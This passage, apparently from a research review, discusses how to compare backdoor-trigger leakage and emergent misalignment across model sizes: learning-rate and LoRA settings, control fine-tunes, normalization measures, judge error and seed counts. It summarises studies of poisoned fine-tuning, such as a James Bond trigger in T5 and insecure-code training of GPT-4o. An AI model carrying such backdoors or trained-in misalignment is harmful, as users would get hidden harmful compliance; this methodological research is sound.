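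The width rule has less support. The sweeps varied rank within each model but didn't compare two sizes of one family on the same task. The theory also assumes a single trainable layer and very large n and r, and it doesn't cover depth. It can help adjust a learning rate that already works at one size, but not find that first rate. A useful shift in a layer's output also doesn't guarantee any particular amount of leakage.

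#### The multiplier is not a second learning rate

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that the multiplier α and the learning rate η aren't interchangeable, though researchers often treat them that way because both make updates larger. The part of each update that comes from changing A or B alone grows as αη. The part that comes from changing both at once grows as αη² and has no guaranteed tendency to reduce the loss. Raising the learning rate therefore increases the share of this less useful part, while raising the multiplier doesn't.

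Sweeps on the 1B and 8B Llama 3 models support this. On the 1B model, larger values of a allowed a lower loss even after the learning rate was tuned for each value. With the learning rate fixed at the best value for full fine-tuning, the best a grew roughly with the square root of rank. It was at least 256 in all four combinations of model and data, far above common settings such as 16 or 64.

In the same paper's theory, the best multiplier a grows with the square root of width as well, by a factor of 1.53 from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 7B. This is compatible with Chen's rule, which recommends gentler training for a wider model, because the two solve for different quantities. Chen and colleagues hold the multiplier fixed and solve for the learning rate, while this paper holds the learning rate fixed and solves for the multiplier. An experimenter should use only one of these rules, because applying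 both would multiply the learning rate by 0.65 and the multiplier by 1.53, leaving their product unchanged.

### What tuned sweeps find

Untuned learning rates have already misled researchers who compare versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. It then compared standard LoRA with up to nine variants on models from 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The methods' best scores were usually within 1 to 2 points of each other.

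Results for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics show how a fixed learning rate can mislead. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, standard LoRA scored 9.1%, while PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the main components of the pretrained matrix, scored 13.7%. When each method used its own best learning rate, LoRA scored 20.5% and PiSSA scored 20.7%. Almost all of PiSSA's apparent advantage came from a learning rate that suited it better than LoRA.

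The same problem arises when comparing two model sizes instead of two methods. If a shared learning rate is closer to the large model's best value, that model will learn more from the same data, which may raise both its trigger strength and its leakage. Lee's experiments measured task accuracy, however, so they don't show that differences in leakage would disappear after tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the same change in learning rate can affect two model sizes differently. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports reinforcement learning runs on two Qwen-based reasoning models. Raising the rate tenfold lowered the 1.5B model's average mathematics score from 29.1% to 23.3%, but the 7B model's only from 53.5% to 53.1%. Nearly all of the 1.5B model's loss came from one test, on which its score fell from 32% to zero. In the paper's experiments on retrieval with images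 and text, the same tenfold increase helped both sizes, by 1.8 points at 2B and 0.8 points at 7B. Neither experiment supports a general rule about model size and sensitivity to learning rate.

### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

The learning rate can also change how broadly a model generalizes from bad data, even when it hardly affects the trained skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give users checkpoints from the middle of training, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training on insecure code early. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This reduced emergent misalignment by 76.5%, with the gap in alignment score between the insecure-code model and its control falling from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance at writing insecure code.

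This test used a single reduced rate on one model, and the training had no trigger. But the 1.8-point change is larger than the whole effect of insecure code in Qwen3-235B, which averaged 1.1 points. A difference in learning rate can therefore matter as much as the differences that Schreiber and Goldstein attribute to size.

In their own comparison across sizes, they set the learning rate for each open model with "established scaling heuristics" instead of holding it fixed. This is a reasonable way to train each model well, but the rate may change systematically with size, and any effect of that change is included in the correlation between size and misalignment. The shared rank of 32 adds a similar problem, since the adapters are smaller relative to each matrix in wider models. If low-capacity adapters spread misalignment more, as in Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, equal rank could make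 the larger models look more susceptible.

### One recipe, a scaling rule or a search

The simplest policy is to use the same adapter rank and learning rate for every size. This answers a practical question, because many users fine-tune whichever model they have with the default settings. It also prevents the experimenter from adjusting the settings after seeing the results. However, the shared settings probably suit one size better than the others.

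Lelle's comparison of the 1.5B and 7B models used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both. If that rate was right for the 1.5B model, Chen's rule would recommend about 0.00013 for the 7B model, so the 7B model was trained at about 1.5 times the recommended rate. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo runs, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of triggered examples needed from 90 to 20. By the same relationship, a 1.5-fold increase would cut the number by about a fifth, whereas Lelle's 7B model needed only a third as many examples as the 1.5B model. The shared rate therefore probably explains a small part of that difference, though learning rate could have a larger effect with a different model and trigger.

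Another policy is to tune the rate at one size and use a scaling rule for the others. This takes little compute, and the experimenter can fix the rule in advance. It is most useful for sizes that are close together, where the correction is small. From Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, for example, the 1/√n rule lowers the rate by only 16%. Over a larger range, errors in the rule can accumulate, and differences in depth and post-training may matter more than width.

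With enough compute, a separate search at each size is best because it makes the fewest assumptions about how the optimal learning rate changes with size. The result still depends on what the search optimizes.

#### What the search should optimize

The search should not optimize leakage. A model learns nothing if the learning rate is low enough, so minimizing leakage could bring it to zero at every model size. Maximizing it would compare worst cases, which may interest someone studying attacks but doesn't show how the models behave under normal training.

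Trigger strength is also a poor target, because tuning for it pushes every model toward saturation and partly removes the differences in learning speed that an equal-dose comparison should preserve.

A better target is the control fine-tune's loss on held-out ordinary examples. The control has no triggered behavior, so the choice of learning rate can't depend on leakage. The experimenter then uses the chosen rate for both the control and the triggered fine-tune.

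This still leaves some freedom, because many learning rates can be almost equally good. In Lee's experiments on Gemma 3 1B with a batch size of 64, standard LoRA scored between 19.7% and 20.5% at three neighboring rates that spanned about a factor of three. The choice among such rates can matter, since in the GPT-4o result two rates with nearly the same task performance produced very different amounts of misalignment. Reporting only the best rate from a search can therefore hide most of the variation that matters for leakage.

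For this reason, experimenters should measure leakage at several good rates. A practical design for two model sizes would be:

1. Train the control at five or more rates spaced a factor of two apart, for each size and rank. If the best rate is at the end of the range, extend the range.
2. Choose the best rate and its two neighbors before training any triggered model.
3. Train the triggered model and its control at those three rates, at one low rank and one high rank, such as 8 and 64.
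4. Report leakage and trigger strength for every combination.

With three seeds, steps 3 and 4 require 72 training runs at a single dose. A researcher who can't run that many should keep both ranks and use fewer learning rates, since Drake and Eberstadt's results show that rank alone can make a size trend appear or disappear. If the larger model leaks more at every rank and learning rate, these settings are unlikely to explain the difference. If it leaks more only at rank 8, the finding applies only to low-rank fine-tuning of those models.

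The adapter's multiplier α should also follow a fixed rule. The usual rule, α = a/r with rank r and constant a, is convenient because the best learning rate should then depend little on rank. Papers should report α itself, the initialization and which matrices have adapters, since the rank and a setting called "alpha" aren't enough to reproduce the training.

### When a large model doesn't fit in memory

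Some settings change with size because of hardware limits. In full fine-tuning with Adam, each parameter needs space for its value, its gradient and two running averages. With 32-bit numbers (fp32), that is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 24 gigabytes for a 1.5B model and 112 for a 7B model, not counting the memory for the text itself. Only the smaller model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Drake and Eberstadt trained their 32B model with LoRA on a single processor, but needed eight 80-gigabyte processors for full fine-tuning.

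Researchers save memory by storing numbers less precisely, compressing the optimizer's averages or using smaller batches. Lelle's recipe, for instance, uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (bf16) and stores the optimizer's averages in 8 bits. These choices confound the comparison only if they differ between the two models, as when only the large model needs them.

Precision can affect what a model learns because bf16 has about 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in fp32. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam's steps are often about as large as the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00002 a typical step is less than half that distance. If the software stores the weights only in bf16 and rounds to the nearest value, the weight doesn't change. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in fp32, but that takes up much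 of the memory that bf16 saved.

If a small model is trained in fp32 and a large one purely in bf16, many of the large model's updates could be lost to rounding, even at the same nominal learning rate. The large model would then learn the trigger less well and might seem to leak less. LoRA is less exposed to this problem during training, because B starts at zero and bf16 can represent very small numbers. The problem can return if the finished adapter is merged into bf16 weights before testing, since rounding may erase small changes.

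Batch size has a large effect when the learning rate stays the same. In Lee's Gemma 3 1B experiments, standard LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0011 scored 20.3% at a batch size of 128 but only 11.7% at a batch size of 16. At a rate of 0.0002, the smaller batch scored higher, 20.0% against 15.9%. An experimenter who reduces only the batch size for the large model could easily mistake the result for an effect of model size.

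Gradient accumulation solves the batch size problem but slows training. The program adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update, as Lelle did with four batches of four examples. The easiest fix for precision and the optimizer is to train the small model under the large model's restrictions. A second run of the small model in fp32 with the standard optimizer then gives a direct estimate of how much those restrictions change its leakage.

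## Correcting for different baseline rates, floors and ceilings

There are three reasons a fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request that lacks the trigger. It may have complied with that request before fine-tuning, fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals (which can happen even with harmless data), or the triggered behavior may have leaked. The first two effects often differ between a small and a large model, so the models' raw compliance rates can differ even if their leakage is the same.

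Baseline rates of harmful compliance vary widely between models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, while the Hindi model Airavata complied with 11.7%. Airavata also refused 40.7% of harmless requests. Across all the models, harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so a model that often refuses harmless requests doesn't necessarily have a low baseline rate of harmful compliance.

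Benign fine-tuning then changes these rates. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on only school mathematics problems. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports how harmful three models' answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.22. These scores don't show a size trend, because the two Qwen scores are within error of each other and the Llama model comes from another family. But someone who compared the 8B and 32B models without the control could easily report one.

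### Three arms for each model

Separating the three reasons requires running the same tests, without the trigger, on three versions of each model: the untouched model, the control fine-tune and the triggered fine-tune.

| Subtraction | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Control − untouched | The effect of fine-tuning on ordinary data |
| Triggered − control | Leakage |
| Triggered − untouched | Both effects together |

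Schreiber and Goldstein published results for all three arms for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used secure code as the control and insecure code in place of triggered data. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Test | Untouched | Secure code | Insecure code | Drop from untouched | Drop from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% | 14.8 | 13.4 |
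| Machiavelli (ethical choices in text games) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 17.7 | 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using the original model as the baseline overstates the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code on the Machiavelli benchmark. It understates the effect on TruthfulQA, where fine-tuning on secure code raised the score by 7.5 points. Because the direction of the error depends on the test, no fixed correction can replace the secure-code control.

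The choice of control data also affects the comparison. *DataShield* (2026) ranks benign examples by how far they shift a model's internal state toward compliance. Training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before fine-tuning, whereas training on randomly chosen benign examples tended to weaken their safeguards. The control therefore needs to use the same ordinary examples for both model sizes.

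A control's rate of misaligned answers can also depend strongly on the test prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with no system prompt, but 60% to 64% of the time under system prompts about secure or insecure code. A copy trained briefly on insecure code gave them 36% to 45% of the time under the same prompts, at least 15 points below the control. Experimenters should therefore subtract the control's rate separately for each kind of test prompt.

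### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a small and a large model receive the same triggered training and produce these rates of harmful compliance. The numbers are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no trigger (c) | 40% | 5% |
| Triggered fine-tune, no trigger (u) | 45% | 15% |
| Triggered fine-tune, with trigger (t) | 90% | 90% |

There are several reasonable ways to turn these rates into one number per model.

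| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | u | 45% | 15% |
| Difference | u − c | 5 points | 10 points |
| Share of the remaining room | (u − c) / (1 − c) | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| Share of the triggered effect | (u − c) / (t − c) | 10% | 11.8% |
| Odds ratio | [u / (1 − u)] / [c / (1 − c)] | 1.23 | 3.35 |

The small model's raw leakage rate is three times the large model's, but the large model leaks more by every other measure because 40 of the small model's 45 percentage points were also present in the control.

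Subtracting the control's compliance rate from the fine-tuned model's gives a percentage point the same weight anywhere on the scale. This is useful for estimating how many extra harmful answers users will get. It misleads near the ceiling, because if the control already complies with 95% of requests, the difference can't exceed 5 points.

The share of the remaining room is the fraction of requests refused by the control that would get an answer after training. It has the same form as a measure of causal strength proposed by the psychologist Patricia Cheng, which *Consilience in Causation* describes. It assumes that leakage affects requests independently of whether the control would have complied. If leakage mostly affects borderline requests, which a permissive model already answers, this assumption fails and the measure understates how strongly training acted on the small model.

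Insecticide researchers use the same formula to correct for mosquitoes that would have died anyway. In *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation*, the experimenters applied it when 5% to 20% of the untreated mosquitoes died, and discarded and repeated any test where more than 20% died. The 20% limit has no special meaning for language models, but the small model's 40% is well above it. Choosing requests that both controls nearly always refuse is safer than relying on a large correction.

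Dividing by the triggered effect measures leakage relative to how much of the behavior the model learned. This ratio is the best of these measures for selectivity, but it is unstable when the trigger has little effect and loses meaning at saturation. It also assumes that the trigger phrase alone doesn't change the control's behavior, which is easy to check by testing the control with the phrase.

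An odds ratio is suitable if we assume that training multiplies the odds of compliance by the same factor for every request. When compliance rates are near zero, it can make tiny changes look large. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives an odds ratio of about 10 but adds less than one harmful answer per hundred requests. If the control never complies, the ratio is undefined.

These measures can disagree. If the small model had gone from 40% to 50% and the large one from 5% to 16%, the large model would look leakier by the difference (11 points against 10) and the odds ratio (3.6 against 1.5). The small model would look leakier by the share of the remaining room (16.7% against 11.6%) and the share of the triggered effect (20% against 12.9%). Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can therefore pick one that favors the conclusion they want.

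*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits the psychologist Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument that some differences between effects depend entirely on the scale of measurement. The invented example is such a case, even though four measures agree. The small model's rise from 40% to 45% and the large model's from 5% to 15% cover separate parts of the scale, so a scale that stretched the 40% to 45% range enough would reverse the ranking.

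Some results don't depend on the scale. If the large model had gone from 5% to 50% while the small one went from 40% to 45%, the large model's range would contain the small model's, so its rise would be larger on any scale that preserves the order of the rates.

### Do safer models have further to fall?

A model's alignment before fine-tuning may also predict how much it changes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models with higher initial alignment scores had larger drops when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). The correlation was still −0.60 after controlling for size. If the larger models in another comparison started out better aligned, this relationship could be mistaken for an effect of size.

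The correlation between a model's starting score and its change in score is hard to interpret because the change is the final score minus the starting score. A model that scores too high by chance at the start will therefore seem both well aligned and prone to large losses, an effect called regression to the mean. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, give an example from medicine. In many trials, blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analysis.

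Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, set out the mathematics for patients recovering from strokes. Let x be the starting score, y the final score, ρ the correlation between them, and k the variance of y divided by the variance of x. Then

cor(x, y − x) = (√k · ρ − 1) / √(1 + k − 2√k · ρ)

If the starting and final scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between starting score and change is −0.71. If the spread is equal but the two scores have a correlation of 0.28, it is −0.60, the value that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for their result.

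Random error in the starting scores probably isn't the explanation. The published effect size for GPT-4o implies that single completions' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on the 10-point scale, so an average over 720 completions has a standard error of about 0.1 points. The differences between insecure and secure code have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across runs. If the changes from the starting score varied by a similar amount, errors of 0.1 points could not produce a correlation stronger than about −0.1 (0.1 divided by 1.3).

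Another possibility is that training pushes all models toward a similar final score, wherever they start. The best-aligned models would then really lose the most, but only because they started with the highest scores. Comparing the spread of scores before and after training would help test this. If the standard deviation grew by more than a third, a correlation of −0.60 would mean that models with higher starting scores tended to finish with lower ones, which convergence can't explain. The paper doesn't report the two spreads, so this possibility remains open.

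Schreiber and Goldstein base their own caution on a better test. Starting alignment hardly predicted the difference between the insecure and secure copies of a model (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). The starting score cancels out of that difference, so it can't create a correlation by appearing on both sides. They suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. That reading is reasonable, but the test is weak. With 23 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.53 to 0.28, and the true uncertainty is greater because most models contributed two runs.

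For a study of leakage, this is a strong argument for subtracting the control instead of the untouched model. Researchers who still want to use the starting rate as a predictor can measure the untouched model twice, with separate samples, and use one measurement to calculate the change and the other as the predictor. Random error in the predictor will weaken the correlation somewhat, but the predictor and the change will no longer share the same measurement error.

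### Ceilings and floors

An early study of poisoning, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), shows how a ceiling can hide a trend. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, using 100 poisoned examples to teach them that any text mentioning James Bond was positive. They counted how often the models labeled negative texts with his name as positive, which measures trigger strength, not leakage.

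The 3-billion-parameter model made this error more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model, but the error rate leveled off between 3 and 11 billion. Wan and colleagues point out that the 3-billion model already had an error rate near 100%. The plateau therefore can't show whether the effect of size stops at 3 billion parameters.

A weaker attack would keep error rates further below the ceiling. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, so that the models saw only positive texts about James Bond, the error rate was 55.6%, compared with 92.8% for mislabeled examples. The 770-million-parameter model reached 24.8%. With error rates this far below the ceiling, a comparison of the 3-billion and 11-billion models could have shown a difference in either direction.

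Wan and colleagues also found the opposite trend on a second task. They trained models to repeat the trigger phrase instead of doing what the prompt asked, and measured how far scores fell on other tasks when the phrase was present. The average drop was 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 for the 11-billion-parameter one. Larger models normally start with higher scores, which can fall further, so a floor is unlikely to explain the smaller drop. The direction of a size trend can depend on the behavior, even with the same models and a similar attack.

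Ceilings can also make effects seem to differ in size. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys experiments on the attentional blink, which is people's tendency to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. The difficulty of the first target seemed to change the size of this effect only in experiments where the accuracy curves converged near 100%.

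For leakage, floors are the more common problem. In the three-arm table, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by less than a point after training on insecure code, while its alignment score fell by 13 points. A researcher using only the refusal test could have concluded that the training did almost nothing. A small pilot at each size, with a few doses and several kinds of test prompt, helps find conditions where neither model is stuck at 0% or 100%.

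### Incoherent answers and the choice of denominator

Small models tend to produce more garbled text, especially after aggressive fine-tuning, and researchers have to decide how to count it. Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct learned to write insecure code. Misaligned answers to general questions made up 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers, which implies that about 27% of all answers were incoherent.

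The original experiment found a rate of 4.7% among coherent answers. The comparable figure in the replication is 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3% to 10.1%, so it agrees with the original. The replication's 4.8% is closer to the original figure, but it has a different denominator, so the two can't be compared directly.

Drake and Eberstadt keep incoherent answers in the denominator to get a conservative rate, so that a model that training has left mostly incoherent can't get a high misalignment score from a handful of coherent answers. In a size comparison, however, this makes a model look less misaligned when it gives more incoherent answers. If a smaller model had the same 6.6% rate among coherent answers as the 32B model but was coherent only half the time, its rate among all answers would be 3.3%.

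The answers that remain after excluding incoherent ones may not be typical, and there may be very few of them to score. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that consisted of code, and one of their smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B, had an effect of −1.46 points with a p-value of 0.151, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. On a scale from 0 to 10, a standard error that large means that at least one arm had no more than about 50 scored completions out of 720, probably because code was excluded. A paper should therefore report both denominators and the share of coherent answers in every arm.

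Compliance and harmfulness need separate scores because counting refusals alone can also miss harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but some of the answers it did give became more toxic, including a death threat to a voter. Counting refusals can instead overstate harm when a small model complies but gives useless instructions.

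### Judges that misread one model more than another

Most studies use another language model to judge the answers. Let θ be the true rate of the behavior, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and q₀ its specificity (the share of other answers it correctly passes). The rate the judge reports is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With that judge, a behavior with a true rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 33%.

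Subtracting the control removes the false alarms if the judge is equally accurate on both arms, but the result still isn't the true leakage:

measured leakage = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true leakage

The factor in parentheses is called Youden's J. If J is 0.9 for a large model's answers and 0.6 for a small model's clumsier ones, a true leakage of 10 points in each will be measured as 9 points in the large model and 6 in the small one. The share of the triggered effect avoids this distortion because J multiplies both its numerator and its denominator, and so cancels. J cancels only if the judge is equally accurate on answers with and without the trigger.

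A real judge's error rates can differ this much between models, enough to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. For one judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. These judges assessed factual correctness, not misalignment, and the models come from different families.

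High overall agreement doesn't rule this out. Drake and Eberstadt checked their judge against GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two agreed on misalignment 97.8% of the time. When only 2% of answers are misaligned, a judge that never detects any would agree about as often. Their judge's alignment scores also correlated at 0.976 with GPT-4o's, which is much more reassuring, but a size comparison needs that correlation checked for each model.

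The choice of judge can also change the size of an effect, because two judges can use the same scale very differently. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same 100 completions to two judges, the average gap between the insecure and secure groups was 1.04 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.54 for GPT-4.1-mini. They had balanced the sample by score, so these gaps don't measure misalignment.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from every model and arm, including enough positive cases to estimate sensitivity. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion if J is low or differs between models.

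### What to report and what to add

Readers can recalculate any of the normalized measures if a paper gives the raw rates at each model size, with and without the trigger, for the untouched model, the control and the triggered fine-tune. These six rates per size belong beside any normalized figure, along with the number of answers behind each. The difference in rates is the best default measure of leakage because it assumes little about how leakage works. The share of the triggered effect is a useful second measure when the question is selectivity.

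It also helps to add a second behavior that no model shows before fine-tuning, such as ending an answer with a fixed nonsense phrase. Every model then starts near zero, so the increase in its rate is almost equal to that increase as a share of the largest increase possible, and loss of refusals can't be mistaken for leakage. A text search can replace the judge.

A phrase that never appears by accident may also never leak, which would leave every model at zero. Near-trigger prompts make leakage easier to detect, and so does measuring the probability the model assigns to the phrase, which can rise long before the phrase appears in an answer. A harmless phrase may also leak differently from harmful compliance, so it should be tested alongside the behavior of interest. If the large model leaks more on both, different baseline rates are an unlikely cause. If it leaks more only on harmful requests,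 its refusal training may be responsible.

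## Seeds, sample sizes and the statistics of a few models

A gap in leakage that remains after every correction can still be due to chance. If a researcher fine-tunes one small and one large model and collects 10,000 answers from each, each leakage rate will be precise to about a percentage point. But each rate comes from a single training run, and another seed could give a different rate. Even with 20,000 answers, the experiment has only two data points on the effect of size.

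In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish one trained model from the procedure that produced it. They pretrained Google's BERT language model 25 times with different seeds so that researchers could test claims about the procedure. Larger models seldom come in such sets. If a developer pretrained its 7B model only once, even a hundred fine-tuning seeds can't show whether a model from a second pretraining run would have leaked as much.

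Suppose an experiment uses S seeds per model and n independent answers per seed. The variance of a model's average leakage around the value typical for its size is

σ²(model) + σ²(seed) / S + σ²(answer) / (S · n)

More answers shrink only the last term, and more seeds shrink the last two. The first term covers everything particular to that model, and only testing more models can average it out.

### How much seeds differ

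Seed noise can be far larger than sampling error. After training on five triggered examples, the trigger strength of Lelle's 7B Qwen model ranged from 3% to 58% across seeds. With 60 test prompts, the standard error from sampling is at most 6.5 points, so most of that spread must come from differences between training runs.

The noise also depends on how far the model has learned the trigger. The standard deviation of trigger strength across seeds was 25 points in the 7B model at five examples but 4 points at 15. In the 1.5B model it was 22 points at 22 examples and 2 points at 23. These are rough figures from three seeds each, but they suggest that noise is greatest midway through learning. Two models trained on the same number of examples can therefore differ greatly in noise, and a noise estimate from the small model may not apply to the large one.

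Control fine-tunes also vary from seed to seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% to 82% of 440 harmful requests across five seeds after four epochs on harmless instructions. Leakage estimates contain noise from both the control and the triggered fine-tune, so the control needs as many seeds as the triggered fine-tune.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's work on emergent misalignment, three models had a significant effect with one seed but not the other. One was Llama-3.1-70B, with effects of 0.99 points (p = 0.051) and 2.06 points (p < 0.001). Counting significant seeds makes these two runs look contradictory, although both effects are positive and the first barely misses the threshold. Averaging the seeds and reporting their spread preserves more information. Across the 11 models with two seeds, the published effects imply a standard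 deviation between seeds of about 0.5 points. A gap between two models, each averaged over two seeds, therefore has to exceed about 1 point to be distinguishable from seed noise, and the whole effect in Qwen3-235B was only 1.1 points.

Three seeds are usually too few even to measure the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning test. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for its true value is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between data sets and recipes they had been trying to interpret.

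They give a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% power at the 5% significance level:

seeds per arm ≈ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ]²

With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. But the share of reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three runs, so noise can vary greatly between measures of the same model. A study of leakage therefore needs a pilot that measures the noise in leakage itself.

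#### Shortcuts with seeds

Large models are expensive to retrain, so researchers tend to use fewer seeds for them, even though that is where a size comparison most needs more seeds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for its models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for its 70-billion-parameter models, which it also trained with lower learning rates and, in most cases, for more epochs. One run is not enough to tell whether the 70B result is typical.

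Another shortcut is to keep one trained model and sample its answers again. *SHARD* (2026) did this five times per prompt because retraining every model was too expensive, but acknowledges that resampling doesn't replace retraining. Resampling estimates only the answer term in the variance formula.

Seeds used to choose a learning rate shouldn't also serve as evidence. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) picked the best rate for LoRA and for full fine-tuning on three seeds each, and the two methods seemed to tie at some ranks. On ten new seeds at rank 128, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in nine.

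### How many prompts rare leakage needs

When a model never leaks in n independent prompts, the highest leakage rate p still compatible with that result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three implies that a model with no leaks in 300 prompts could still have a true leak rate of about 1%. If a small and a large model both show no leaks on 300 prompts, one could be leaking about 1% of the time and the other never.

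Comparing two low rates takes many more prompts. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the difference between leakage rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per model if the controls never show the behavior. If both controls show it 1% of the time and the triggered models show it 2% and 3% of the time, leakage still differs by 1 point, but detecting that difference takes about 5,400 prompts for each of the four fine-tunes.

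*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* used 5,000 queries without the trigger. Its rates of 1.2% for the 7B Qwen model and 0.8% for gpt-oss-20b correspond to about 60 and 40 activations. If query sampling were the only source of noise, this difference would be barely significant (p = 0.04). A seed-to-seed standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points in each model would raise the p-value to 0.10. With a two-word trigger, the rates for the three models were 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and with four words all three were 0.1%, or about five activations each. At such low rates, 5,000 queries are too few to show a trend.

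#### Answers to the same question

Repeated answers to one question resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to different questions. If each question gets m answers and their correlation is ρ, then N answers are worth

N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, Drake and Eberstadt's 800 answers to eight questions would be worth about 73 independent answers.

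Their published results suggest that the problem is real. For LoRA on the 32B instruction-tuned model, they pooled four seeds and found that insecure code raised misalignment by 3.3 points more than secure code did. If the 3,200 answers per arm were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.3 points wide. The reported interval runs from 0.8 to 6.3, about four times as wide, presumably because it allows for similarity among answers to the same question or from the same run.

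Questions also differ in how much misalignment they reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same eight questions to secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o. The gap in alignment score ranged from 2 points on a question about a troublesome husband to 32 on "What is your wish?" The average gap was 13 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 23 if we treat the eight questions as a sample from all the questions they might have asked.

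Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives standard errors that account for related questions. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both answer the same set. If their scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models. Asking each question repeatedly helps less. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's average, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements such calculations.

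Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to account for variation across both seeds and test examples. It draws both at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. The method works well with their 25 seeds, but with three it understates the seed part of the standard error by about 18%, so a small study should use more seeds or a wider interval.

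### The correlation across 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.67 between model size and emergent misalignment comes from 13 models. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for it:

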